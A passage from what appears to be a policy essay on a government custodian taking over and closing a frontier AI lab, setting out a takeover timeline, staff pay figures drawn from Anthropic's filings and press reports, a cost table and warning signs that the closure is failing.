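| Two years | Nobody | Nobody | Only those whose knowledge is still dangerous | The rest of the 400 | 12 permanent staff and Congress's auditors |

**Before the takeover**, the custodian hires 12 engineers and researchers, ideally a year ahead, to study the lab from outside. It signs contracts with another 28 systems engineers and security specialists, most of whom learn the lab's name only the night before. It reaches an agreement with the lab's cloud company and drafts two lists, one of the closure staff and one of the people who could rebuild. The auditor's rehearsal should test whether all 40 experts can start work within a day, since the FDIC had never held a full rehearsal before it needed one.

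**On the first day**, the custodian dismisses the directors, the chief executive, the chief scientist and anyone else who decides which models to train. For simplicity, these are assumed to be ten people, all among the 400. A few stay on briefly as advisers without access to any system.

Dismissing people may not be enough at a lab with an unusual governance structure. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes a trust that can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. A single share held by the co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If a custodian dismissed Anthropic's directors but left these rights in place, their holders could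 elect a second board that claimed to run the company by the next morning. A halt law should therefore transfer every such right to the custodian, as the banking statutes do with shareholders' powers.

Also on the first day, all 5,000 employees are offered 45 days' work or leave at one and a half times their salary. The custodian cuts everyone's access to the weights and training code, then restores only the access the closure staff need. Two of the custodian's experts join each of the 15 functions, and the other ten shut down AI agents and read access logs. The 50 people who belong to both groups are the greatest risk, because their work gives them access to the files a rebuild would use. Each of them should work alongside one of the custodian's engineers.

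**During the first week**, 20 of the experts privately interview the 500 people on the two lists. Each expert does five interviews a day, so this takes five days. A frontier researcher working for the custodian compares the lists with the lab's code records to find anyone the managers left out. The closure staff then get individual awards, with most of the money paid when an outside engineer confirms the result.

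The 350 researchers not needed for the closure go on paid leave, which should also postpone the 60-day deadline that many foreign researchers would face after a dismissal. The other 4,500 keep their 45 days' pay but may take any job at once, including at a rival lab. Some of them will know more than the custodian thinks, but paying them all to stay away would cost far more than the rest of the plan.

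**At three months**, the outside engineer checks that training has stopped, that the weights are in safekeeping, and that customers have moved to other suppliers. If the work passes, 100 of the closure staff leave with their awards, and the 50 who could help rebuild join the others on leave. If it fails, the custodian keeps the staff in the functions that are behind and releases the rest. Over the following months, the custodian moves researchers from leave into public posts, grants or permitted private jobs, and its own researchers review what each of them is working on.

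**At two years**, the payments stop unless Congress renews the halt. Most of the 400 should be free to leave by then, because progress at other labs will have made their knowledge out of date. But if the halt covered only this lab, that progress means the other labs have done the work the government wanted to prevent.

### What the staff earn

The best recent pay figures come from Anthropic's filing, mostly through press reports. In *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, Kabir (2026) calculated that the company spent about $107,000 per employee per month in the third quarter, or $1.28 million a year, averaged over everyone from researchers to sales staff. This is probably slightly low, because it divides the quarter's costs by the headcount at the end of September, and the company was growing during the quarter.

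Most of this pay is in shares. In the first half of the year, stock-based pay rose by $1.9 billion and cash pay by $510 million, according to EconoTimes, so cash was about 21% of the increase. If cash was also about 21% of the $1.28 million, the average employee got roughly $270,000 a year in cash.

Researchers' offers vary enormously:

- Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining*, a job advert, lists a salary of $350,000 to $850,000.
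- In another advert, for a post that favours some knowledge of AI safety research, Anthropic offers $315,000 to $340,000 plus shares.
- OpenAI's British arm spent about £2.3 million per employee in 2025, mostly on salaries and share awards, as Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reported.
- Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) puts most frontier-lab researchers at about $1 million a year and the few most sought-after at over $30 million. The research group calls these ballpark estimates.

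The US civil-service pay limit is less than a sixth of average pay at Anthropic. The limit would not apply to the lab's own staff, so a custodian could pay a researcher $1.28 million while she is on leave, but a government testing body would have to pay her less than $200,000 for her work. The halt law should let the custodian top up her salary in a public post, which would cost no more than keeping her on leave.

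### What the plan would cost

The low-pay estimate assumes both groups earn $350,000 a year, the bottom of the range in the pretraining advert. The high-pay estimate assumes $1.28 million, except for 20 stars among the 400, who get $30 million each. Closure staff get double pay for three months, half of it as an award. The stay-away payments cover 350 people for two years and 50 people for 21 months.

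The custodian needs 12 experts for a year before the takeover, 40 for the first three months after it and 12 for the remaining 21 months. Each expert costs $500,000 a year in the low estimate and $1 million in the high one.

| Cost | Low pay | High pay |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days' pay for the other 4,500 | $225 million | $225 million |
| Closure staff | $26 million | $96 million |
| Researchers paid to stay away | $276 million | $2,157 million |
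| The custodian's experts | $22 million | $43 million |
| Total | about $550 million | about $2.5 billion |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the researchers whom the custodian pays to do nothing for the lab. In the high estimate, the 20 stars cost $1.2 billion, more than the other 380 combined. Paying the stars the same as everyone else would save $1.15 billion, the largest saving from any single change. Ending the stay-away payments after one year would save about $1.1 billion. Doubling the number of closure staff would add only $96 million, and doubling the number of the custodian's experts would add $43 million, so a custodian should not save money on the people who check the work.

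The $1.15 billion for the stars would probably be badly spent, because money doesn't reliably keep them. Kabir mentions a researcher who joined Meta on a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and left after a year. The stars are the people investors would most like to back, and Epoch AI points out that they remember the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. A ban on the work and limits on chips are likely to do more than another $30 million.

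The payments may also matter little to many ordinary employees, because they are already rich. Anthropic sold its shares to the public in November at $83 each. At that price, its employees held about $232 billion, or $44 million each on average, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*. Early hires pull this average up. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, relays an estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million, which would put the typical holding at around $10 million.

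The timing of a seizure would therefore matter. Anthropic's employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day, and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. An employee with $10 million in shares who sold all she could would then have $4.5 million before tax. Ten such people could put $45 million into their own company without raising money from investors, about twice the estimated cost of the main training run for Thinking Machines' first model. If the government acted before employees could sell, they would have less money to start again, but they would also lose far more in the halt and so be angrier.

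Some staff would presumably accept the loss. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore) reports that Anthropic asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. A candidate who says she would stay for the work may mean it, but a halt would end that work too.

A large lab could afford the plan. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the share sale, more than 50 times the high estimate of the plan's cost. But he also counted roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy compute, and those suppliers would want the same cash. The custodian should set the staff's money aside on the first day, before the suppliers try to claim it.

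The estimate leaves out legal costs, compute contracts and any compensation for the lab's owners. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its offering price. If a court ordered the government to pay even 1% of such a sum, the payment would be six times the cost of the staffing plan.

### Signs that the plan is failing

The custodian should choose its warning signs before the takeover and decide who must act on each one. For this lab, they might be:

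- A closure function is down to seven people. It can still work, but two more departures would stop it.
- Two counts of the copies of the weights give different totals.
- The closure date slips twice for the same reason.
- Three people from one research team refuse leave pay in the same week, or hire the same lawyer.
- Researchers stop answering the custodian's calls, or give vague accounts of a new employer.
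- A new company with no product hires several of the 400, and its investors won't say what it does.
- A cloud company reports that an unknown customer wants thousands of chips for training.
- The custodian's experts have agreed with the lab's staff about everything for a month.
- The custodian's experts begin leaving for rival labs.

Three people who refuse leave pay may just want to teach. The custodian should ask why they refused before it calls a lawyer, and do so within a day or two. A slow closure can usually wait a week for an answer, but by then a team that has found money and chips in another country may be out of reach.
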